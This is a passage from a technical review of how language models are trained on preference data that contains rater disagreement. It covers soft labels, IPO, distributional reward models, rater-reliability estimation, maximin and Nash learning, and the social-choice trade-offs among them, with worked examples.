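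Their method spends the money where the small model is probably most wrong. Three larger models make their own predictions, and their average serves as a stand-in for the truth. If the small model gives a probability $p$ and the larger models average $q$, the expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$$

Suppose the small model gives a 90% probability that someone prefers the first output. If the larger models also give 90%, the expected error is 0.09. If they give 30%, it is 0.57, and that comparison is a much better use of the budget. The developer can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the simulator has predicted badly so far, or to a group that is especially important for the product.

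With true labels for 20% of comparisons, chosen in this way, the trained models recovered 75–86% of the average improvement from using true labels for all of them. But the total improvement was small. For people in the training data, the prediction score rose from about 83 out of 100 with only simulated labels to about 85 with only true ones. True labels for the same number of randomly chosen comparisons recovered about 40% of that gap.

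The "true" labels in these training experiments also came from a model, and the people were fictional. The result therefore shows that the method can reduce the number of labels needed when one model stands in for the people and another is used to predict their labels, but not that a fifth of the usual human data is enough.

A separate test used survey answers from 3,130 real Americans, each of whom answered 30 multiple-choice questions, but did not train a model on them. The small model's average score was 42–44 in each of the four regions of the country. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 60–67, depending on the number of options, so the small model was often confidently wrong. Its average was 23–26 for the worst-simulated tenth of people in each region.

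Ding and colleagues define the worst-simulated tenth of people by their scores, not by a shared background. Regional averages differed by only about two points, but this tenth scored 18–20 points below the average for their own region. Checking that a simulator works equally well in every region would therefore miss most of the problem.

Prioritising one group can worsen results for others. When the researchers doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the fictional people, that tenth received over a third of the labelling budget. Its score rose by 9–10 points, but the overall average fell, as did the score of the people simulated least accurately. Also strongly prioritising people with low scores reduced those losses. A developer who uses simulated raters should at least buy real answers from a random sample of the target population and check each person's errors before deciding whose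 votes to simulate.

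## Labels and losses that keep the disagreement

After collecting the votes, the developer has to put each contested pair into a form that a loss function can use. Suppose 100 people compare two pictures of a square, and 60 prefer $y_1$ while 40 prefer $y_2$. The table lists the main ways to treat that pair.

| Treatment | What the model learns from a 60–40 pair | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | Nothing directly | A broken image or a confusing question caused the split |
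| Majority label | $y_1$ is better, with no limit on how much | Raters are applying a written rule |
| Pool all votes | A random person prefers $y_1$ with 60% probability | Each pair has only a few votes |
| Soft label | The same 60% | Each pair has many votes |
| Tie | Neither is better | Raters said they saw no difference |
| Weight by rater reliability | Anything from 60–40 to near-unanimity, depending on who is in the 40 | Some raters are careless and the task has a correct answer |
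| Predict a spread of scores | How much people like each picture, and how much they differ | The developer wants to find divisive outputs or avoid them |

### Dropping pairs and taking majorities

Dropping contested pairs is an established practice. *Diverging Preferences* mentions that the usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out examples with high disagreement. A model trained on that version has to generalise to contested pairs from pairs on which people agree.

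Filtering also works badly when each pair has few raters. If the population splits 60–40 on a pair, three random raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the pair will pass the filter. In 23% of those cases, all three will have picked the less popular picture. The filter therefore removes most contested pairs but keeps the rest with labels that hide the disagreement.

When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, a majority label discards the size of the majority, so DPO has no finite target for the reward gap between the two. This is acceptable if the minority misapplied a rule, but if a pair splits 60 to 40 because tastes differ, the label is wrong for 40% of the annotators.

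### Soft labels

A soft label states the vote share instead of a winner. Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_1$, and let $d=s_\theta(x,y_1)-s_\theta(x,y_2)$ be the gap between the implied scores of the two outputs. The soft-label DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p\,\log\sigma(d)+(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-d)\,\big]$$

The first term rewards the model for ranking $y_1$ higher, and the second rewards it for ranking $y_1$ lower. With $p=1$ the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary DPO. Eric Mitchell proposed this form in 2023 as "conservative DPO", a name many papers use. Some developers use label smoothing, which sets $p$ to the same value, such as 0.9, for every pair. This treats all pairs as equally doubtful, so it does not capture which ones divide people.

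For the 60–40 pair, the loss is 0.693 when training starts and the gap $d$ is zero. It falls to a minimum of 0.673 at a gap of about 0.41, then rises again, reaching 0.927 at a gap of 2. Training therefore reduces the gap when the model has become too confident, which never happens with a majority label.

With a 60–40 label, the formula is the average loss over 60 votes one way and 40 the other, so it has the same minimum. Soft labels therefore have the same weakness as pooled votes. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that starts at 50–50, a 60–40 label still leads to a 98–2 output. To get a 60–40 output, the developer would have to enter a label of about 51%.

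Pooling votes gives a pair with ten votes ten times the influence of a pair with one, whereas soft labels give the two pairs equal influence unless the developer adds weights. Soft labels also need enough votes on each pair to estimate a share. If a pair has only three votes and they all agree, the label is 100%, which brings back the unlimited gap. A standard statistical remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, which lowers the label to 80%.

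In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested soft labels on human disagreement. They converted each rater's answer into a number with a range of uncertainty around it, centred on 0.9 for "clearly better", 0.7 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. They then combined the raters' numbers into one soft label per pair and trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with the soft-label loss. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary DPO on majority labels.

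On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, the soft-label model matched the human preference 90.0% of the time, against 79.5% for ordinary DPO. On contested pairs, its predictions were on average 8 percentage points from 50–50, against 10 for ordinary DPO. This second measure is the distance from 50–50 on every contested pair, so a model that correctly predicted 60–40 would score worse than one that wrongly predicted 50–50. The starting model, with no preference training, scored almost as well on this measure as the soft-label model.

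More usefully, they looked at what the models wrote in response to prompts that had divided raters. In the starting model's answers, 29% of two-word sequences were distinct. Ordinary DPO reduced this to 23%, while the soft-label method raised it to 44%. Training on majority labels seems to have made the model's answers less varied on prompts where people wanted different things.

Soft labels account for only part of these gains. In a version of the experiment with AI raters, changing how the votes were combined raised accuracy from 78.5% to 85.5% with ordinary DPO, and the soft-label loss then raised it to 90.0%. The new way of combining votes also gives less weight to raters far from the consensus. With four raters and the paper's settings, the rater furthest from the consensus gets about 7% of the weight instead of 25%. If three raters say $y_1$ is clearly better and one says it is clearly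 worse, the label is about 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a plain average.

### Recording ties

A tie usually counts as half a vote for each side. In the earlier example, where 36 people preferred one output, 24 preferred the other and 40 had no preference, this gives a soft label of 56%, while discarding the ties gives 60%. At β = 0.1, the trained model would produce $y_1$ about 92% of the time with the 56% label and 98% with the 60% label, so discarding ties makes the result more one-sided.

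Counting a tie as half a vote for each response produces the same label whether annotators are indifferent or evenly split between the two. A developer who needs to tell these cases apart has to keep ties in the data as a separate answer and train with a loss that uses them.

Unlike a missing label, a 50% label pulls the score gap back towards zero, and so pulls the model's odds back towards the reference model's. This is sensible if people are divided or indifferent and the developer wants to keep the reference model's balance. It is a problem if the reference model strongly favours one of two equally popular outputs, because the label then helps preserve that imbalance.

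### Other ways to restrain the majority

#### IPO's bounded target

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), the alternative to DPO from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, gives training a fixed distance to travel. Let $g$ be the change in the log-odds of the winner over the loser since training began:

$$g=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big]$$

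The squared error is zero when $g$ equals $1/(2\beta)$, and going further increases the loss.

On a contested pair, each vote for $y_1$ pulls the log-odds towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and each vote for $y_2$ pulls them towards $-1/(2\beta)$. The log-odds settle at the average, $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which is also the target in the soft-label version of IPO. For a 60–40 pair at β = 0.1, the average is 1, which gives the 73–27 output mentioned earlier.

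With β = 0.25, IPO produces output shares close to the vote shares. If the model starts at 50–50, a 60% vote share gives an output share of 60%, an 80% share gives 77%, and a unanimous vote gives 88%. A developer who wants a model's outputs to vary roughly as people's tastes do could therefore start with β near 0.25.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a model can have zero IPO loss and still rank a pair the wrong way round if the reference model favoured the loser strongly enough. For example, if the reference model produces $y_2$ nine times as often as $y_1$ and β = 0.25, even a unanimous vote for $y_1$ raises its share of the two only from 10% to 45%. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two outputs, so both could become much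 rarer while the ratio stays on target.

#### Geometric averaging

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes a different approach, in which close votes count for less. The method replaces the winner's and loser's probabilities in DPO with weighted geometric averages of the two, and the loss simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,d\big)\big]$$

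The factor $2p-1$ is the winning margin, so it is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for 60–40 and 0 for 50–50. The table shows how hard one training step pushes the 60–40 pair apart under each loss, leaving out a factor of β that all three share. A negative number means the step pulls the pair back together.

| Current gap $d$ | Majority label | Soft label | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
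| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.08 |

Soft labels and geometric averaging at first push the model equally gently towards the majority's choice. With soft labels, the push stops when the model's preference matches the vote share, and reverses if the model goes past it. Geometric averaging keeps pushing towards the majority's choice. Its loss on the pair has no finite minimum, so it only slows the move to 100–0, which the model would still reach with enough training.

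The paper defends this by arguing that a model should produce good outputs, and that a model that fits the votes accurately may not. Its toy example has 100 possible actions, with two clusters that are common in the training data. One of these clusters is in a region of low reward. The soft-label loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the resulting model's most likely action was still in the low-reward cluster. Ordinary DPO and geometric averaging moved probability to the higher-reward region.

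That argument is convincing when one output really is better and $p$ measures confidence about which. The paper's experiments fit this case, because a language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. A label of 70% meant that the AI rater was fairly sure, not that people had disagreed. When $p$ is the share of people with a particular taste, the aim may be only to fit it accurately, and a loss that keeps pushing the model towards the majority preference is a poor choice.

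#### A different β for each pair

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary DPO but gives every pair its own β, between 0.03 and 0.3. Three AI models name the main difference between the answers in each pair (such as safety, factual accuracy or style), then rate its size and their confidence that the recorded preference is justified. The product of these two ratings sets β, so a debatable difference in style gets a low value. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares chatbot answers, this method did better than a single tuned β on two of four base models after adjustment for answer length.

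He and colleagues say that a small β keeps the model close to the reference, but the formulas for the optimum imply the reverse. A small β does make each training step weaker, so a short run moves the model less, but it also moves the optimum further from the reference. For pooled 60–40 votes, the optimum is 79–21 at β = 0.3 and practically 100–0 at β = 0.03. Giving subjective pairs a low β therefore protects the minority only if training stops early.

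### Predicting a spread of scores

All the losses so far give each output a single score. A distributional reward model instead predicts a range of scores to represent how differently people would value the output. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023.

Their mean-and-variance model gives each output $y$ an average score $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(y)$, and assumes that people's scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

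$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted chance that a randomly drawn score for $a$ beats a randomly drawn score for $b$. Suppose $a$ has an average of 1 and $b$ an average of 0. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts a vote of 92–8. If both are 2, it predicts 64–36.

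The categorical model predicts the probability of each score in a fixed, evenly spaced set. Because it doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve, it can represent the ratings of an image that half the population loves and the other half hates.

A 60–40 vote on one pair could mean either that the averages are close or that the spreads are wide. The model has to infer which from an output's record against many others. An output that wins about half its votes against both weak and strong rivals is probably divisive, while one of middling quality would usually beat the weak rivals and lose to the strong ones. In the simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options above 0.8 split the population in half, and the models correctly predicted wide spreads for those options.

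The model also attributes indecision and careless clicking to spread, so separating them from differences in taste still takes repeat judgements.

#### Measuring hidden influences

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise how much the reward model is missing with a version of $r^2$, a statistic familiar from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(y)]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma(y)^2]}$$

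The numerator is how much the average score varies from one output to another, and the denominator is that amount plus the typical spread of scores for a single output. A value near 1 means that differences between outputs explain nearly all the variation in the scores. A low value means that something outside the model's input, such as who was rating or how they understood the question, strongly affects the scores.

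They tested the measure on the helpfulness and harmlessness choices in HH-RLHF. Mean-and-variance models had an $r^2$ of 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. On the two combined, with no record of which question each rater had answered, it fell to 0.53. The categorical model's values also fell, but were lower throughout (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41). An $r^2$ of 0.53 therefore means little on its own, since the categorical model also had that value on the harmlessness data alone. Values are comparable only between datasets, using the same type of model.

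#### Optimising a low quantile

The spread can also be used to choose cautiously between outputs. Siththaranjan and colleagues ranked answers by the 0.01 quantile, the score that only one draw in 100 would fall below. For a normal distribution, this is about $\mu-2.33\sigma$. An image with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 gets −1.5, so it ranks below one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, which gets 0.3.

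They applied this to their jailbreak test, where a harmful answer rates well on helpfulness but badly on harmlessness, so its scores should have a wide spread. With the combined data, ranking answers by the categorical model's low quantile put the harmful answer first 13.4% of the time, down from 25.1% with the ordinary reward model. Ranking this way was 66.2% accurate at judging helpfulness on harmless requests, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The improvement came from using the low quantile, since ranking by the categorical model's average score put the harmful answer first 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. These percentages describe the reward models' choices between prepared answers, and the researchers did not train a chatbot on the scores.

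The experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a defence against jailbreaks, but it showed that pooled votes still contain evidence of a conflict that nobody recorded. Using a low quantile also favours bland outputs over divisive ones, which suits a shared public square better than poems or paintings. Estimates of the first percentile depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, because few datasets have enough votes on one output to measure that percentile directly.

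### Can reward models spot a contested pair?

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested each model on 500 new pairs to see whether it could predict people's preferences and distinguish pairs people disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the second ability. It is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For single-score models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two scores as the sign of a contested pair.

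| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Single score, all votes | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 loss | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, new loss | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

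Single-score models did no better than chance, even when they trained on every vote. In theory, pooled votes should produce a small score gap on a 60–40 pair, but this assumes unlimited votes and a gap that can be set freely for each pair. A real network learns from features that many pairs share, such as length. If most people like longer answers, the network may give a large gap to any pair that differs greatly in length, including pairs where people disagree about whether the longer answer is better. Keeping the votes is therefore not enough if the model cannot represent the disagreement in them.

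Models trained with the 2023 loss detected some disagreement but were much less accurate. That loss uses only which output won, so it ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike. Zhang and colleagues' new loss distinguishes all three. It treats a score difference below 0.5 in either direction as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one, then trains the model to predict how many raters gave each answer. It also accounts for people judging similar outputs similarly.

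Modelling the spread of raters' score differences, as well as the average, makes it possible to distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones. Suppose two outputs have the same average score. If the difference between a rater's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 across raters, the model predicts about 90% ties. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 13% ties, and 62% of raters have a significant preference in either direction. A soft label would be 50% in both cases.

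The last model in the table predicts how likely a rater is to give each score from 1 to 5, and flags an answer as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 are likely. It needs individual ratings, which MultiPref doesn't have.

An AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 is better than guessing but too low to rely on when deciding what to do with a particular pair. A predictor this weak would be more useful for choosing which pairs to show to extra raters, where a wrong guess wastes only a few votes.

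Pan and colleagues reported much higher AUROCs on their own sample of MultiPref pairs: 0.75 for ordinary DPO on majority labels and 0.81 for their soft-label method. Their starting model already scored 0.73, so it had most of this ability before preference training. The two studies used different base models, samples and methods of deriving a preference score from a model. Single-score training may therefore not fail everywhere, and developers should test whether it fails on their own task.

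### Treating dissent as unreliability

Other research assumes that every pair has one true preference and that raters sometimes report it wrongly. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses expectation–maximisation to estimate how reliable each rater is while training the language model.

Let $q_k$ be the current estimate of rater $k$'s reliability, and let $p$ now stand for the model's own probability that the rater's recorded choice is the true preference. The first step calculates the probability that the label is correct:

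$$w=\frac{p\,q_k}{p\,q_k+(1-p)(1-q_k)}$$

The second step trains the model with $w$ as a soft label and resets the rater's reliability to the average $w$ over all their votes. Suppose a rater with a reliability of 0.9 chooses an output that the model gives only a 20% probability of being preferred. Then $w$ is 0.69, and the vote still counts mostly for the output the rater chose. With a reliability of 0.6, $w$ would be 0.27, and the vote would count mostly for the other output.

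Cao and colleagues tried this on MultiPref, estimating the reliability of each of its 227 raters. For Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with the new method. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 28.8% to 31.8%. A second AI judge also favoured the new method. Most raters' estimated reliability ended near 1, but a persistent minority's ended much lower.

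Some of the labels that the method rates as unlikely to be correct are plainly wrong. In a different dataset, one prompt asked for a single category number and nothing else. The response labelled the winner gave the right number but followed it with a rambling series of invented questions, while the loser gave the number and a short explanation. The method estimated a chance of about 4% that this label was correct. Correcting such labels is useful where a task has a right answer or a written rule, and there is no good reason to preserve the errors for the sake of diversity.

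On a matter of taste, the same arithmetic can erase a minority. Suppose 80% of raters always prefer colourful images and 20% always prefer plain ones, and the model has correctly learned the 80–20 split. Everyone starts with a reliability of 90%. If the model's predictions stay fixed, the estimates change as follows:

| Round | Rater who likes colour | Rater who likes plain images |
|---|---|---|
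| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 97% | 69% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 12% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 3% |

By the fourth round, training counts nearly all of the minority's votes as votes for colour. In a real run, this would make the model more confident about colour, which would lower the minority's reliability further.

A rater who clicks at random agrees with the majority half the time, so their reliability settles at 50%, where the formula gives their votes no influence. The method therefore treats a random rater better than a consistent dissenter, whose votes it reverses. Real minorities agree with the majority on many other pairs, which should keep their reliability from falling that far, and in practice the method updates its estimates gradually, but training still pushes the model in the same direction.

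MultiPref has no repeat judgements, so we can't tell whether the low-scoring raters were careless or had consistent tastes of their own. The AlpacaEval gains don't settle this either, because an AI judge applies one standard to every answer. A model can score higher by moving towards that standard while serving some people worse.

*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) corrects labels without using rater identities. It compares how strongly the model in training favours the recorded winner with the recent average. If support is unusually strong, the method gives more weight to the recorded label. If support is unusually weak or negative, it gives more weight to the reversed label, and if support is near the average, to a tie. The loss for a tie is $\log(1+e^{|d|})$, which is lowest when the score gap $d$ is zero. Training begins with plain DPO and introduces corrections only later, in proportion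 to how clearly one of the three readings stands out.

The resulting models beat plain DPO in an average of 60.5% of comparisons across 57 combinations of dataset, base model and test, with another AI model as the judge. RE-PO beat plain DPO in 49.2% of the same comparisons, which is no improvement, but these did not include MultiPref, which identifies its raters. When Cho and colleagues swapped 20% of the labels in one dataset, their method gave an average weight of 47% to reversing the swapped labels and 20% to reversing the others.

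The tie option gives contested pairs little protection, because the weight on a tie hardly rises when raters disagree. On MultiPref, that weight averaged 8.1% for unanimous pairs, 9.0% for pairs that split the raters and 10.0% for pairs that most raters called a tie. The method can detect weak evidence in the model's own scores, but not that two groups of people each have a clear preference.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the model's early mistakes may reinforce themselves, since its current predictions determine which labels to change. As a check, they show that the weight on reversing a label predicts when an independent reward model scores the rejected response higher, with an AUROC of 0.78. This is reassuring about factual errors, but less so about subjective pairs, because a second model that had learned the majority's preferences would also score the minority's choices lower.

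On a subjective task, a developer who suspects careless rating can instead give more weight to people who tend to repeat their own choices, whether or not others agree with them. This reduces the influence of people who click at random, but not of someone who always prefers plain images. Consistency scores are rough for any one person, so the weights should stay fairly close to the group average unless a rater has judged many repeated pairs. The estimates from RE-PO can still help to identify whom to check. A reliability well below 50% is hard to explain by random clicking, so those raters are worth retesting or interviewing before training reverses their votes.

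## Choosing a rule for one shared model

A record of disagreement doesn't settle what a shared model should produce. Suppose 80% of people belong to group M and 20% to group N, and the model can produce X, Y or Z. The table shows how much a member of each group values each output, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Output | Value to M | Value to N | Average per person | Value to the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
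| **X** | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 |
| **Y** | 7.5 | 4 | 6.8 | 4 |
| **Z** | 5 | 6 | 5.2 | 5 |

Majority rule picks X, which every member of M ranks first. Averaging picks Y. Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off group as well off as possible, picks Z. More data wouldn't make the rules pick the same option, because the table already contains all the information about these people. If everyone votes for the option they value more, ordinary preference training picks X, whether it follows the Borda count or the Copeland rule.

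### The case for each rule

Majority rule uses only which output each person prefers, so nobody has to decide whether M's feelings are stronger than N's. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* argues that an output that beats every rival by majority vote best represents a population. The drawback is that majority rule ignores how much each person gains or loses. In the example, choosing X over Y gives each member of M 0.5 more and each member of N 3 less.

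The average takes that loss into account. Someone who didn't know which group they would belong to, and wanted the highest expected value, would choose Y. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal argument from the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences over uncertain prospects obey the standard axioms of rational choice, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual values. But a high average doesn't guarantee everyone a decent result. If M were 90% of people, X would have the highest average and members of N would get 1 again.

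Maximin protects a group that is too small to win votes, but it does not account for how small the group is. Z would still win if N were 1% of people, even though moving from Y to Z means each member of M would lose 2.5 and each member of N would gain only 2.

Another problem with maximin is that votes don't show who is worst off. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that adding a constant to all of one group's values changes none of its choices. With 5 added to each of N's values in the table, maximin picks Y. With 10 added, it picks X. The votes in both cases are the same as in the original table. The ranking by average doesn't change, because the constant raises every output's average equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining values that avoids this problem.

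A developer could fix the zero point by measuring each group's gain over a baseline, such as the reference model's output. This makes maximin well defined but favours the status quo. Because M and N rank the three outputs in opposite orders, any change from the baseline makes one group worse off, so maximin keeps whichever output the model started with.

The average also depends on assumptions about measurement, because votes show only the product of choice sharpness η and the difference in value. If members of N are twice as sharp as the developer assumes, their real loss from choosing X over Y is 1.5 instead of 3, and X has the higher average.

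### Training for the average or for the worst-off group

To train for the average, a developer can fit a separate reward model for each group, average their scores weighted by group size, and train the language model on the averaged score in the usual way. If the reference model produces X, Y and Z equally often and β = 0.1, the trained model produces Y about 88% of the time and X about 12%. The groups' scores are difficult to get because the developer must know which votes came from the same person or group.

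Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train for the worst-off group instead. Their objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. The method doesn't need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are. It assigns each rater to whichever reward model best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments settle. In each round of language-model training, it then finds the group that currently gets the lowest reward and updates the model to raise it.

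In the example, this procedure wouldn't stop at Z, because M is the worse-off group there, with 5 against N's 6, and the next updates would favour M. Without a pull towards the reference model, the optimum is to produce Y 22% of the time and Z 78%, which gives both groups an average of 5.56. *MPO* (2025) relates maximin to a weighted average of the groups' rewards, using whichever weights make the result worst. Here those weights are 44% for M and 56% for N, so N gets more than half the weight in training although it is a fifth of the population.

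Chakraborty and colleagues trained a single reward model on the preferences of two groups of raters who disagreed, both simulated with GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. On three pairs of simulated groups, the maximin model won 56–60% of comparisons by the second group's standards. A model trained with a single reward on the 10:1 data won 45–46%. However, the researchers describe fitting the maximin reward models to evenly split raters, so the fairer comparison is with a model trained with a single reward on an even split. That model won 52–54%, and with 50 prompts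 a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Maximin training produced reviews that were positive and short, while the single-reward model produced positive but long ones. This is a real improvement, but the two preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't test the harder case in the example, where no output gives both M and N what they most want.

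#### Maximin with DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same idea to DPO. They minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;\mathcal{D}_g)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. After each comparison, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that rater's group by a factor that grows with the loss and is corrected for the group's size, then rescales all the group weights to add up to 1. Groups that the model fits badly therefore have increasing influence on training. Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-off groups on survey data about global opinions. They also warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a version that balances worst-group and average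 performance.

A group can have a high loss even when the model serves it as well as possible. If the group's members split 50–50 on every pair, its loss can't fall below 0.69, while the loss of a group whose members all agree can fall almost to zero. The algorithm could therefore give most of the weight to a group whose loss it can't reduce any further.

The method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn to answer each group differently. If the developer removes the names to get one shared model, the method resolves direct conflicts less usefully. When everyone in group M prefers one output and everyone in group N prefers the other, the higher of the two losses is smallest when the score gap is zero. The model then keeps the reference model's odds between the two outputs, which neither group chose.

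### Nash learning and majority cycles

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two outputs and predicts the vote share for the first. Training then becomes a game between two language models, in which each produces an output and the one that more people prefer wins. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, the aim is to find the model that does best against its toughest opponent:

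$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

$P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an output from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. Both players have the same options, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent.

Voting theorists call this solution a "maximal lottery". *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to work by Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. A lottery here is a set of probabilities for producing each output, and a maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that the target of Nash learning is a maximal lottery. If one output beats every other by majority vote, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%, so Nash learning would always produce X in the current example. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs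 with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the solution is a single output only when such a majority winner exists.

Sometimes no output beats all the others, even though each person has a perfectly consistent ranking. Suppose 100 people rank three pictures of a square, which show a fountain, a garden and a market:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Fountain | Garden | Market |
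| 35 | Garden | Market | Fountain |
| 25 | Market | Fountain | Garden |

The fountain beats the garden 65–35, the garden beats the market 75–25, and the market beats the fountain 60–40. Whichever picture the model produces, most people would prefer one of the others. RLHF has to break this cycle. The garden has the highest Borda score (0.55, against 0.525 for the fountain), so with a small enough β the model would nearly always produce the garden, even though 65 people prefer the fountain to the garden.

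The maximal lottery produces the fountain 50% of the time, the market 30% and the garden 20%. With three outputs in a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. The fountain is the most likely because the garden beats the market by 50 votes, the largest margin. Against the garden, the lottery wins by 30 votes when it draws the fountain (50% of the time) and loses by 50 votes when it draws the market (30% of the time), so it breaks even on average. It also breaks even against the other two pictures.

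Linear programming can find the lottery exactly when the list of possible outputs is short. A language model has too many possible outputs to list, so Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning uses self-play instead. Self-play compares the model's outputs with those of its earlier versions, and training makes the winning outputs more likely.

In practice, developers also penalise both players for moving away from the reference model. With two outputs, this gives the same result as IPO, but with more outputs the methods diverge. IPO and RLHF measure an output's win rate against a fixed comparison set, while Nash learning measures it against the model's own outputs. One benefit is that adding exact copies of an output to the set does not change the maximal lottery, although Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can.

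When there is no cycle, the maximal lottery gives minorities no share of the output. A 51–49 vote leads to the same output as a unanimous one unless the pull towards the reference model prevents it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) therefore proposes a rule that aims for proportional representation. Simple proportionality can, however, leave both groups worse off than a compromise would. In the example, producing X 80% of the time and Z 20%, in line with each group's favourite, gives M an average of 7.4 and N an average of 2, while always producing Y gives them 7.5 and 4.

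### Does RLHF serve people well on average?

Suppose a developer accepts the average as the goal but has only anonymous votes. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far below the best possible average the trained model could fall. They call the answer a method's distortion:

$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average value any permitted model could give}}{\text{average value the trained model gives}}$$

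A distortion of 1 is perfect. A distortion of 3 means that some population gets a third of the value it could have had. "Permitted" means no further from the reference model than the developer allows. Values run from 0 to 1, everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with the same η, and the number of votes is unlimited.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each person gives one vote, no method can guarantee a distortion below

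$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

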